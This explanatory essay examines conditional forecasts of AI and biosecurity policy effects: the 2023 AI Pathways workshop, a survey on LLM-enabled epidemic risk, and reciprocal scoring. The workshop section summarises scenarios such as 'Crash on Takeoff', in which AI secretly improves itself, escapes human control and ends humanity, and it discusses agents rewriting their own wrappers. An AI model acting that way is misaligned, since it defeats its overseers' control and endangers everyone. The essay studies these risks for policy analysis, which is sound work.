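*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* suggests that people should keep asking themselves why they believe something, and should make forecasts using one another's diagrams. It gives the example of a forecaster who thinks in terms of "institutional competence", a single factor that affects how a government handles many problems. If he assumes that a competent government would both pass the law and respond well to emergencies, comparing diagrams may reveal that assumption.

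Explanations take time, however, and people are good at inventing them. A forecaster can describe in detail how licensing would slow reckless companies but forget that it might drive some of them abroad. A detailed explanation may therefore make an estimate more persuasive without making it more accurate.

#### Randomising some decisions

Deciding at random removes selection altogether, but only for the decisions made that way. Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise have accepted. A reader replied that the bets would also have to be conditional on the decision having been random. The licensing example supports the reader's point in a slightly different set-up. If the government tossed a coin 5% of the time and otherwise behaved as before, the risk given adoption would fall only from 3.9% to 3.5% and the risk given no adoption would stay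 at 1.9%, so the law would still look harmful. If forecasters were asked only about the cases settled by the coin, they should say 1.4% given adoption and 2.8% given no adoption.

Dynomight describes a scheme of this kind, in which the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. If she rolls 1 to 19, she refunds all the bets and decides however she likes, with the market prices to help her. If she rolls a 20, the bets stand and she decides by tossing a coin.

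*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects that such schemes invite manipulation. Suppose the organisers let bets stand only 1% of the time and refund them otherwise, and officials follow the market in 80% of the cases where bets are refunded. A bad contractor who props up his own price would win the contract about 79% of the time but risk his money on a bad outcome only 0.5% of the time, so he could afford to risk almost 160 times the contract's value. Honest traders would have little reason to bet against him, since they would nearly always get their money back. The larger payouts that Chen and colleagues require would address this, but somebody has to fund them. The essay goes too far in claiming that no payment rule can both reveal causal effects and let officials act on them, since Chen and colleagues prove that one exists for traders who don't care which option wins.

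Major policies are too important to decide at random. Dynomight hopes that NATO will never decide on a no-fly zone by coin toss, and few people would want a government to choose an AI treaty that way. Random choice is more suitable for smaller measures. A regulator that can audit only some developers in the first year could draw their names at random, and forecasters could predict how many security failures the audited and unaudited groups would each have. Another option, which Hanson has proposed for elections, is to use only near-ties, where the result is almost random. But a law that passed by one vote might be unusually weak or contested, so its effect could differ from that of a law with broad support.

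### Effect, adoption and advocacy

The licensing law's effect is 1.4 points however likely Congress is to pass it. A campaigner also needs to know how much her work would change the chance that it passes. If she raised that chance by ten points whether or not there was an incident, she would lower the risk by 10% × 1.4, or 0.14 points. If Congress was certain to pass the law anyway, her work would not lower the risk.

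The effect of her work also depends on whether it raises the chance of adoption after an incident or without one. Suppose she drafts a bill and keeps it ready, which raises the chance of adoption after an incident from 60% to 70%. An incident has a 20% chance, and the law lowers risk by 5 points if there is one, so her work lowers the total risk by 20% × 10% × 5, or 0.10 points. Suppose she instead raises the chance of adoption without an incident from 5% to 15%. The law lowers risk by only 0.5 points in that case, so her work lowers the total risk by 80% × 10% × 0.5, or 0.04 points. The second approach adds four times as much to the overall chance of adoption but lowers risk by less than half as much. This assumes that a law works equally well when it comes after an incident. If passing it early would also prevent incidents, the second approach would look better.

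Forecasters also need to know what "no policy" means. Hanson notes that a market may show almost no difference between accepting and rejecting a proposal if traders expect it to be adopted soon even after a rejection. The small gap then reflects a short delay and is weak evidence about the policy's effect. He suggests first proposing a commitment not to reconsider the policy for a long time if it is rejected. A survey can avoid the same problem by specifying how long the government goes without the policy, since blocking a law until 2028 may have a much smaller effect than blocking it until 2100.

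## Two exercises that put numbers on policies

Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute asked forecasters at a 2023 workshop how likely certain developments were with and without particular AI policies. FRI asked similar questions in a survey on biological risk published in 2025. Officials can weigh answers like these against a policy's cost, which they can't do with a panel's ratings. But both exercises mostly asked what would happen if a government adopted a policy, not what would happen if somebody imposed it.

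### The AI Pathways workshop

In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Metaculus ran the two-day AI Pathways workshop. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and in March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that about 20 people took part. They worked in teams, each with specialists in AI and AI policy and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the published figures are medians of the specialists' and forecasters' answers combined.

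The organisers began by writing four stories about the world in 2030. The stories differed in how quickly AI advanced, whether one developer or several led, and whether companies and countries cooperated.

- In "The Pause Perdures", society has decided not to build systems much more capable than GPT-4, after some minor disasters and a consensus among experts.
- In "Gatekeeper", an international organisation controls the only superintelligent system and prevents anyone from building a rival.
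- In "Accelerando, Diminuendo", competing companies build many powerful systems, people leave more and more decisions to them, and by 2030 the human population is falling sharply without most people knowing.
- In "Crash on Takeoff", a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, people lose control of the process, and humanity is extinct by 2030.

The organisers then asked the specialists which developments would make each story more likely, and ranked the answers. For the 20 or so most important developments, they looked for policies the US government might adopt and agreements the leading AI companies might make. They turned these into conditional questions for the teams.

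For example, the central event of "Crash on Takeoff" is self-improvement. Programmers had just released Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, which turn a language model into an agent with a wrapper, a program that breaks a goal into steps and sends them to the model. An agent might repeatedly rewrite its own wrapper to become more capable. The wrapper reaches the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, so a government could try to prevent this kind of self-improvement by restricting which requests a model's API accepts. The teams estimated how likely such self-improvement was with and without that rule.

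| Event | Condition | If the condition holds | If not | What the pair concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents improve their own wrappers | API restrictions | 67% | 90% | Effect |
| Agents improve their own wrappers | API restrictions and export controls on models | 60% | 90% | Effect |
| More than ten developers are at the frontier in 2030 | Compute restrictions | 68% | 51% | Effect |
| The US restricts training compute by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 30% | 10% | Adoption |

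The compute restrictions in the last two rows would limit how much computing power a company could use to train a model. The export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the US to open-source a language model above a certain capability level.

A "moderate catastrophe" was any AI disaster that led a head of state, or a minister or adviser of similar rank from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, to express concern publicly. Politicians express concern easily. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%, and the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then at 2%.

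### How much would API restrictions achieve?

Aldred concludes that making API restrictions more likely could be a high-impact project for anyone worried about self-improving agents. The other forecasts from the workshop give some reason to doubt this. Participants gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and API restrictions together with export controls a 5% chance. A single person who held both views would expect export controls in about five out of seven futures with API restrictions.

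We can therefore work out what she would expect from API restrictions alone. The probability of API restrictions and self-improvement is 7% × 67%, or 4.7%. The probability of both policies and self-improvement is 5% × 60%, or 3%. That leaves 1.7% for self-improvement with API restrictions but no export controls. Futures with only API restrictions have a total probability of 2%, so the chance of self-improvement in them is 1.7% / 2%, or about 85%. API restrictions alone would be associated with a drop of only about five percentage points from 90%, rather than 23.

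The 85% is rough, because the inputs are rounded medians from a handful of people and may not be consistent with each other in the way one person's forecasts would be. It also doesn't prove that export controls would produce most of the effect, because a Congress that passed both policies might be unusually frightened of AI and might also pass other laws that the workshop didn't cover.

The order of events matters too. If agents began to improve themselves in 2025 and Congress responded with API restrictions in 2026, that future would count towards the 67%, even though the restrictions came too late to prevent it. Forecasters who had such futures in mind would give a higher figure than the chance of self-improvement under restrictions imposed in advance, and so would understate the policy's effect.

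Self-improvement is also not a catastrophe in itself. Participants thought it very likely, but they thought AI very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, so they must have expected most self-improvement to be harmless, at least at first. Suppose every such disaster started with an agent rewriting its wrapper, and that API restrictions would prevent about a quarter of these cases. The restrictions would then lower the 2% risk to 1.5%. An official would want this figure, but the published forecasts don't include it.

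The forecasts suggest that compute restrictions could have the side effect of keeping more developers at the frontier. Some participants reasoned that the largest companies could no longer pull ahead by using more computing power. This could intensify the race between developers, though the team that discussed it expected the slowdown in AI progress to matter more. The 51% and 68% are hard to reconcile with the workshop's forecast that only about four developers (quartiles of two and seven) would be in contention when somebody builds AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Some developers might drop out before then, or the forecasts may differ because small teams with different views made them.

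### The 2023 forecasts in late 2026

The workshop's forecasts about adoption and several other forecasts can be compared with what happened. Some deadlines are ambiguous, since "by 2025" could mean the beginning or the end of that year, but the outcomes in the table are the same either way.

| Event | Probability in 2023 | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US requires developers to report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, until January 2025 |
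| An open-source model equals GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes |
| Three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to limit development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | Arguably yes |
| Both main candidates meaningfully discuss AI in the 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No |
| US restricts training compute by 2025 | 10%, or 30% after a moderate catastrophe | No |
| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No |
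| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | About 25% | No |
| US restricts training compute by 2027 | 15% | Not so far |
| US restricts APIs to prevent self-improvement by 2027 | 7% | Not so far |
| US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030 | 16% | Not so far |

The participants' biggest mistake was about reporting requirements. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Participants had expected a warning shot to make such policies much more likely, but Biden acted without one. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, ending the requirement. A forecast that a government will adopt a policy by a certain date doesn't cover how long the policy will last, and a rule that ends after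 a year will usually achieve less than a permanent one.

Whether the companies made a joint commitment depends on how strictly the term is defined. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and 13 other companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself. Because the thresholds differ by company, and the British and South Korean governments published the text, a strict judge might say that the companies hadn't issued a joint statement. Six companies later signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, which might also count (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement*, September 2026).

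Some events came too late or fell short. In September 2026, well after the workshop's deadline, Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to the news agency ANI. In the September 2024 debate, Kamala Harris mentioned AI only in passing, as a race for the US to win. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US and China had agreed to a dialogue on very advanced AI, which is less than a treaty.

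The seven forecasts in the table that have a result average a Brier score of about 0.43, using the 10% figure for compute restrictions. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.5. Almost half of the participants' total penalty comes from the reporting rule. The result for the joint commitment is doubtful, but this doesn't affect the average because a 50% forecast gets the same score either way. Seven results are too few to show much about the participants' skill.

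They also can't show whether the participants were right about the policies' effects. The US never adopted the API restrictions, so there is no outcome to compare with the 67%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". This claim is broader than saying that agents are rewriting their own wrappers. It fits the participants' high forecast for a world without restrictions, but it doesn't show that restrictions would have made a difference.

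Events since 2023 have undermined one assumption behind the export controls. Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 matched GPT-4 on many standard tests in July 2024. SiliconANGLE reported that in a comparison Xiaomi cited in September 2026, Xiaomi's own open model came first, followed by two other Chinese models. A US law against open-sourcing powerful models would not stop Chinese companies from releasing theirs. Forecasters who answered the same question today might therefore expect much less from the controls than the participants did in 2023.

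### A survey on epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked about a narrower danger in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The survey ran between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME. Of the experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other. FRI recruited the experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a professional consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks.

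Each participant estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that language models had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can troubleshoot laboratory work.

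For the policy questions, participants assumed that AI had already enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. They considered two sets of safeguards. In the first, leading AI models had to stay proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and companies protected them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules). In the second, the major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders.

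| Assumption | Median expert's risk of an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts expected the two sets of safeguards together to bring the risk close to its starting level, whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts. The 0.4% estimate applies only if governments and companies adopt both. A government that required screening but let companies release powerful open models couldn't count on the same reduction.

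According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI's abilities and also thought that safeguards could lower the risk substantially. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups may have disagreed less this time because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is much less extreme than extinction, and because forecasters have past epidemics and laboratory accidents to start from.

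#### Reading the estimates

Two of the experts' estimates seem inconsistent. A model's high score on a written test raised their median estimate to 1.5%, but evidence that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus raised it only to 1.25%, even though practical success would seem to be the worse sign. One possible reason is that a model with a high test score might also help trained biologists, and the difference between the two medians may be chance. Experts who consider 13 scenarios in a row may also raise their estimate by about the same amount for each, without weighing how alarming it is.

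An official can still use the estimates to put a value on the safeguards. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or about two thirds. The question covers only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so the safeguards save at least 850 lives a year on average. If the official values each life at $5 million, the safeguards are worth at least $4.25 billion a year, and she can compare this with what the safeguards would cost AI developers, DNA companies and researchers worldwide.

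The official should count only part of this benefit, because AI may never enable half of non-experts to make a virus. An expert with the median views can consistently give that scenario at most a 24% chance (0.3% divided by 1.25%). She would therefore count at most about a quarter of the benefit, plus whatever the safeguards achieve in less dangerous futures.

The comparison may also understate the benefit. The question behind the 1.25% doesn't appear to have ruled out the safeguards, so some experts probably expected governments and companies to adopt them. Suppose an expert thought adoption had a 20% chance. Her 1.25% would be a weighted average of 0.4% with the safeguards and about 1.46% without them, and the safeguards would lower the risk by 1.06 percentage points instead of 0.85.

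As with audits in the 2023 ratings, experts may have pictured different jailbreak safeguards, from a filter that amateurs can bypass to one that stops professionals. The screening requirement is more specific, but its effect still depends on enforcement and on whether buyers could order from a country without such a law.

The published medians also don't show how much individual experts disagreed. FRI gives 95% confidence intervals for the medians, but these show how precisely the survey measured each median, and in a large survey they would be narrow even if the experts disagreed widely. The later survey about the Active Site trial is a better guide to disagreement. Parry and colleagues report that the middle half of its estimates spanned a factor of 200. An official who took the low end of that range would care much less about the safeguards than one who took the high end.

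### The test that models had already passed

Most participants expected models to reach the abilities in the 13 scenarios between 2030 and 2040. The median participant thought no model would match the best virology team until after 2030. In April 2025, about two months after the survey closed, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already had. Williams and colleagues think models had probably also met another of the conditions, which involved long written questions about biological threats. According to TIME, Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was testing models on the virology test without the forecasters' knowledge while they were giving their answers.

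*TIME* combined the two results in the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had said that their estimate would rise to 1.5% if a model passed the test, and a model had passed it, but they might not give that estimate after seeing it happen. Someone who thinks a test is too hard for AI until the 2030s probably also has a picture of what a system that passes it would be like. When a model passes years early, she may conclude that AI is more dangerous than she thought. She may also conclude that the test is easier for a language model than she expected, and so is weaker evidence of how much the model could help an amateur in a laboratory.

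The later survey suggests that many forecasters did not raise their estimates fivefold. FRI ran it months after SecureBio had published o3's result and defined the outbreak slightly more broadly. The median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%, even before the forecasters learned the result of the Active Site trial. FRI asked different people, so this can't show whether any of the original experts failed to change their estimates as they had said they would. *TIME* reported in 2025 that FRI planned to survey the original group again, which would show this.

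Another estimate from 2025 gives some support to the size of the increase the experts estimated. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgment and the frequency of comparable events. The model assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that tests of the other steps in an attack also give worrying results. Under these assumptions, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist rises about sixfold. The estimate is highly uncertain, and it isn't fully independent of the survey, because both use expert judgment.

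The 0.4% estimate assumes safeguards that governments have not yet fully put in place. When *TIME* wrote about the study, US law did not require DNA companies to screen their orders. *AIxBio = Big Promise + New Risks*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, mentions a newer US screening policy that covers only federally funded research. Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. Companies also continue to release powerful open models.

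### Comparing the exercises

No 2026 FRI or Metaculus exercise seems to have estimated how much a specific AI policy would lower the risk of a catastrophe. The closest is the economic survey by Karger and colleagues, which the table compares with the two earlier exercises.

| | AI Pathways | Biorisk survey | Economic survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the forecasts | Spring 2023 | December 2024 to February 2025 | October 2025 to February 2026 |
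| Participants | About 20, with five or six per question | 46 experts and 22 superforecasters | 159 experts and superforecasters, and 401 members of the public |
| Outcome | Self-improving agents, number of developers | Epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Growth and labour force participation |
| Time horizon | Mostly 2025 to 2030 | 2028 | Up to 2050 |
| Policies | API, compute and export restrictions | Protection of AI models, screening of DNA orders | Six economic policies |
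| Form of the policy question | Risk if the US does or doesn't adopt the policy | Risk at a given level of AI ability, with or without mention of safeguards | Effect of each policy |

The biorisk survey is the better designed of the two exercises about risk. More people answered each question, and its outcome is a harm that a government would pay to prevent. The workshop asked about self-improving agents, and an official would still have to guess how dangerous those would be. The survey also asked about a single year, while the workshop's published forecasts about self-improvement have no deadline, so readers can't tell whether a participant expected API restrictions to prevent self-improvement or only delay it.

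The biorisk survey is also less open to confounding. Governments would be more likely to require screening if AI had started to help amateurs make viruses, and that help would also raise the risk of an epidemic. The survey's participants assumed the same level of AI ability with and without the safeguards, which removes that source of error. Workshop participants had to imagine why the US might have restricted APIs, and one obvious reason was a sudden jump in what agents could do.

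Some confounding remains in the biorisk survey, and it could bias the estimates in either direction. Governments might require screening because the police had just stopped an attack, which would make the safeguards look less effective than they are. Countries that can agree on screening may also have public health agencies that are good at detecting outbreaks early, which would make the safeguards look more effective than they are. Stipulating that a lottery decided whether the safeguards were adopted would remove both errors.

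Unlike the biorisk survey, the workshop also had participants estimate whether the government would adopt the policies. An official could use such estimates to decide which of two equally effective safeguards to work on. Each exercise therefore supplied part of what she needs, and the work of 2026 is similarly divided. LEAP's ninth wave covered adoption, while the MIT panel compared the risk with and without unspecified safeguards.

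FRI's *About FRI* page still lists conditional policy forecasts among its main lines of work. The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting has tried letting others choose the policies. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes how the Centre gave competition entrants forecasts on five AI scenarios, including autonomous weapons and effects on the workforce, and asked them to write the kind of short policy paper that officials give to ministers. This tests whether forecasts help people write advice. To find out whether the advice would lower the risk, the Centre could give the winning papers to a second group of forecasters and ask them to estimate the risk with each proposal in force and with it blocked.

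## Rewarding accuracy when nothing can be checked in time

The Brier and logarithmic scores both need an outcome. A forecast about 2100 won't have one until most of today's forecasters are dead, and *The Extinction Tournament* repeats a worry among the blog's readers that nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. Someone rating a policy has to estimate the risk both with the proposal in force and with it blocked. Only one of those forecasts will ever get an outcome, so the forecaster would never learn how accurate the pair had been.

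### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing the missing outcome with the judgment of other skilled forecasters. The organisers recruit people with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each team's members research and discuss the question, then each submit a forecast. The organisers pay forecasters according to how close their forecasts are to the other team's median, so everyone gets a score within days.

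To rate a policy, each team makes one forecast for the world as it is and another for the world with the policy imposed immediately. The first forecast includes some chance that the government adopts the policy later, so the paper also describes a version with a third forecast, for the case where the government doesn't adopt it immediately.

Suppose the question is how likely AI is to kill a million people by 2050 if Congress has to pass the licensing law tomorrow. Team B's members say 1%, 2%, 4%, 5% and 8%, so their median is 4%. The organisers pay each member of Team A $100, minus $2 times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between that member's forecast and 4%. Someone who said 5% gets $98, and someone who said 10% gets $28. They pay Team B's members in the same way, using Team A's median.

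Suppose a member of Team A has spent a week on the question and settled on 5%. She can't see Team B's answers, but she knows its members are skilled, have access to the same evidence and want the same prize. Unless she has reason to think they will err in a particular direction, her best guess at their median is 5%, which is also her best guess at the truth.

The weak point is that any number works if everyone submits it. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and believe that anyone who does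 it will reach the same figure, the only equilibrium left is 500 million. The second belief is a strong assumption for AI risk, because skilled people who study it seriously often reach very different figures.

### A test against real outcomes

The first of the paper's two experiments used questions whose answers would soon be known, so the researchers could compare reciprocal scoring with ordinary scoring. In early June 2021, 1,284 members of the public forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. For each quantity, they gave a best guess and four other percentiles, such as a number they thought the true value had only a 5% chance of falling below.

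The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes for closeness to the actual outcomes, and another for closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the $100 prizes went to people drawn by lot. The table gives each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so a more negative number means greater accuracy. (The lottery group's own median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its average.)

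| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error over all five percentiles | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse when all five percentiles were counted (p = 0.03), but that measure is a poor one. It adds up the squared distance of each percentile from the outcome, so a forecaster can expect to do best by giving her best guess five times, which would hide her uncertainty. The researchers had shown the group scored on outcomes an example in which a narrower range earned a better score. That group's typical range was narrower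 than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so the reciprocal group may have lost points for reporting its uncertainty more honestly.

The experiment supports only the claim that, over less than four weeks, people who try to predict a good panel's forecast do about as well as people who try to predict the outcome itself. The panel was also much more accurate than the participants. When two equally skilled teams predict each other's forecasts about 2100, neither has a track record of forecasting that far ahead.

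### Thirteen policies against COVID-19

In the second experiment, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records spent two weeks in the summer of 2020 forecasting American deaths from COVID-19. They forecast the total for 2020 as things stood, and then what it would be if the government immediately imposed each of 11 policies and two bundles of policies nationwide. The organisers paid them by reciprocal scoring.

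The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The table shows how many deaths the forecasters thought some of the policies would prevent in 2020. The first column gives the median of the individual estimates. The second gives the group's median forecast without the policy minus its median forecast with it.

| Policy | Median of individual estimates | Difference between group medians |
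|---|---|---|
| Bundle of stay-at-home order, mask mandate and free masks | 48,000 | 48,800 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

Unlike ratings on a scale, these figures have units and cover combinations of measures. The separate estimates for the three measures in the bundle add up to about 65,000 deaths prevented, more than the forecasters' estimate for the bundle as a whole, so they evidently thought that the measures overlapped. But a minister should ask how the researchers calculated a published effect, because the vaccine prize prevents no deaths by one method and 15,000 by the other.

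Accuracy is harder to judge. The teams' forecasts for a world without new policies can be compared with what happened, and they were much too low. Their pooled median for 2020 was 285,000 deaths, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths and gave a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the country had passed 300,000 by the end of September. Their ranking of policies could still be right, since a mask mandate might be better than closing schools however many people were dying.

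Karger and colleagues therefore compare the ranking with later research. In line with the ranking, a study of 114 European regions found that bans on large gatherings did little and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. But several other studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. They suggest this mismatch arose because the order in the tournament was stricter than most real American ones. That may be so, but if a difference in definition can excuse a mismatch, the matches are also weaker evidence that the ranking was accurate.

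### From forecasts to questions, explanations and policies

In the 2022 programme paper, Karger and colleagues extend reciprocal scoring to a tournament's other outputs. For distant events they propose "shadowing", in which forecasters estimate the event and separately predict the other team's median estimate. They hypothesise that accuracy declines more slowly with distance in time under reciprocal scoring, because forecasters get immediate feedback.

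To rate questions, each team builds a conditional tree and skilled forecasters from outside the team estimate the probabilities on its branches. The team tries to maximise the evidence ratio, which for an event A and a later outcome X is

|mean P(X|A) − mean P(X|not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation of the two sets of forecasts),

where ε prevents division by zero. If the forecasters average 20% after a "yes" and 5% after a "no", with standard deviations of 4 and 2 points, the ratio is about 15/3, or 5. A high ratio means that the answer would move people a lot and that they agree on where it would move them. Unlike VOI, the ratio leaves out the probability of A, so a team that cared only about its ratio could fill its tree with nuclear attacks on Tokyo.

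The outcomes of short-range questions provide a check on explanations, but there is no such check for policies. Instead, the teams predict each other's estimates of a policy's effect on every branch of the best tree, which should show where they disagree. If they are far apart, they can read each other's reasons and try again.

### When matching others pays better than being right

The most serious objection is that two teams can converge on a number other than the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a stable Schelling point (an answer people choose when they have to coordinate without talking), provided they all expect the others to strive for accuracy. But a famous published estimate is also a Schelling point.

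The 2021 paper's formal model shows when this matters. A forecaster loses α(*f* − θ)² for the distance between her forecast *f* and the truth θ, because she cares about being right, and π(*f* − *m*)² for the distance from the others' average *m*, because of the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

*f* = (α × her estimate of θ + π × her estimate of *m*) / (α + π).

In the model, her two estimates are equal, so she reports what she believes. But the model assumes that before doing any research, the forecasters consider every answer equally likely. If they all start out favoring the same answers, the result changes.

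Suppose everyone knows of an estimate of 100 million pandemic deaths, and one forecaster's equally reliable research points to 500 million. Her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects the other forecasters' research to average 300 million too, and expects them to average their findings with the well-known figure and say 200 million. If she wants only the prize for matching their forecasts, she should say 200 million. If she expects them to reason as she does, she should say 150 million. Repeating this reasoning brings the forecasts down to 100 million, where nobody's research affects them. If everyone gives equal weight to the truth and the prize, she should say about 233 million. So reciprocal scoring works best for people who already care about the truth, and a bigger prize can make the forecasts worse.

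The forecasters in the COVID-19 tournament knew about this temptation. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes didn't, though their reports differed from their beliefs by only 15% on average. Seven people said they treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased in a certain direction.

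Both papers reply that organisers should recruit people whose records give nobody a reason to expect bias. This reply is weaker for AI than for most subjects, because superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI's progress in mathematics in 2022. A forecaster who noticed this and corrected for it would lose money if the other team hadn't done the same. In the 2022 tournament, the most profitable forecast of extinction from AI would also have depended on whether the organisers paid people to match the superforecasters or the AI experts.

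Dissenters with private knowledge have a similar problem. If a forecaster has read an important article in a language that few people know, she may do better to ignore it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will find most relevant information. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But her prize depends on the other team's median. The few who find the article would have to persuade about half their team, and months of argument in the 2022 tournament persuaded hardly anyone.

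Finally, the teams' agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the organisers paid them to agree and both teams read the same epidemiological models and news. A high correlation mainly shows that a second team would probably give similar advice.

The same caution applies to people who predict their peers well. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best peer predictors in its 2022 tournament gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. This might reflect good judgment, but it might also reflect who took part. More than half of the participants were superforecasters, who mostly gave low estimates, so anyone with a low estimate could have scored well by assuming that other people agreed with her.

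### Other scores that need no outcome

Reciprocal scoring is one of several methods for scoring answers that can't be checked in time. In Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose each one. They earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. If 30% of a panel thinks a law would backfire and the panel had predicted 15%, those who said so gain ln(30/15), or 0.69. Dissenters can therefore do better under this method than under reciprocal scoring, because even an unpopular answer can earn a bonus. Choice-matching also asks for an answer and a prediction, but it bases part of each person's score on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted everyone else's.

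Proxy scoring compares a forecast with a stand-in for the outcome, such as the average forecast of a skilled crowd. Surrogate scoring estimates the likely outcome from other people's reports and corrects for errors in that estimate. Output agreement is the most similar to reciprocal scoring because it pays two people for giving similar answers. Bo Waggoner and Yiling Chen proved that it elicits what the two know in common, which is consistent with the concern about private knowledge. None of these methods can detect a mistake that everyone shares.

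### Twenty-three percent of what?

Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. One of the first questions FRI put to its LEAP panel described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, but FRI's report said the average expert thought there was "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match that scenario.

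In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the question had not asked for a probability. A forecast share of the panel is not a probability, just as a forecast share of the vote is not, because a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. The blogger titotal then worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and discussed it with FRI.

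In a version of titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. She should therefore expect an average share of 23% × 90% + 77% × 20%, or 36%. FRI scores by squared error, so that is her best answer. Under a score based on absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because progress probably won't be rapid. Neither number is her probability of rapid progress. Someone who thought rapid progress was almost impossible could also answer 23%, if she expected about a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" whatever happened.

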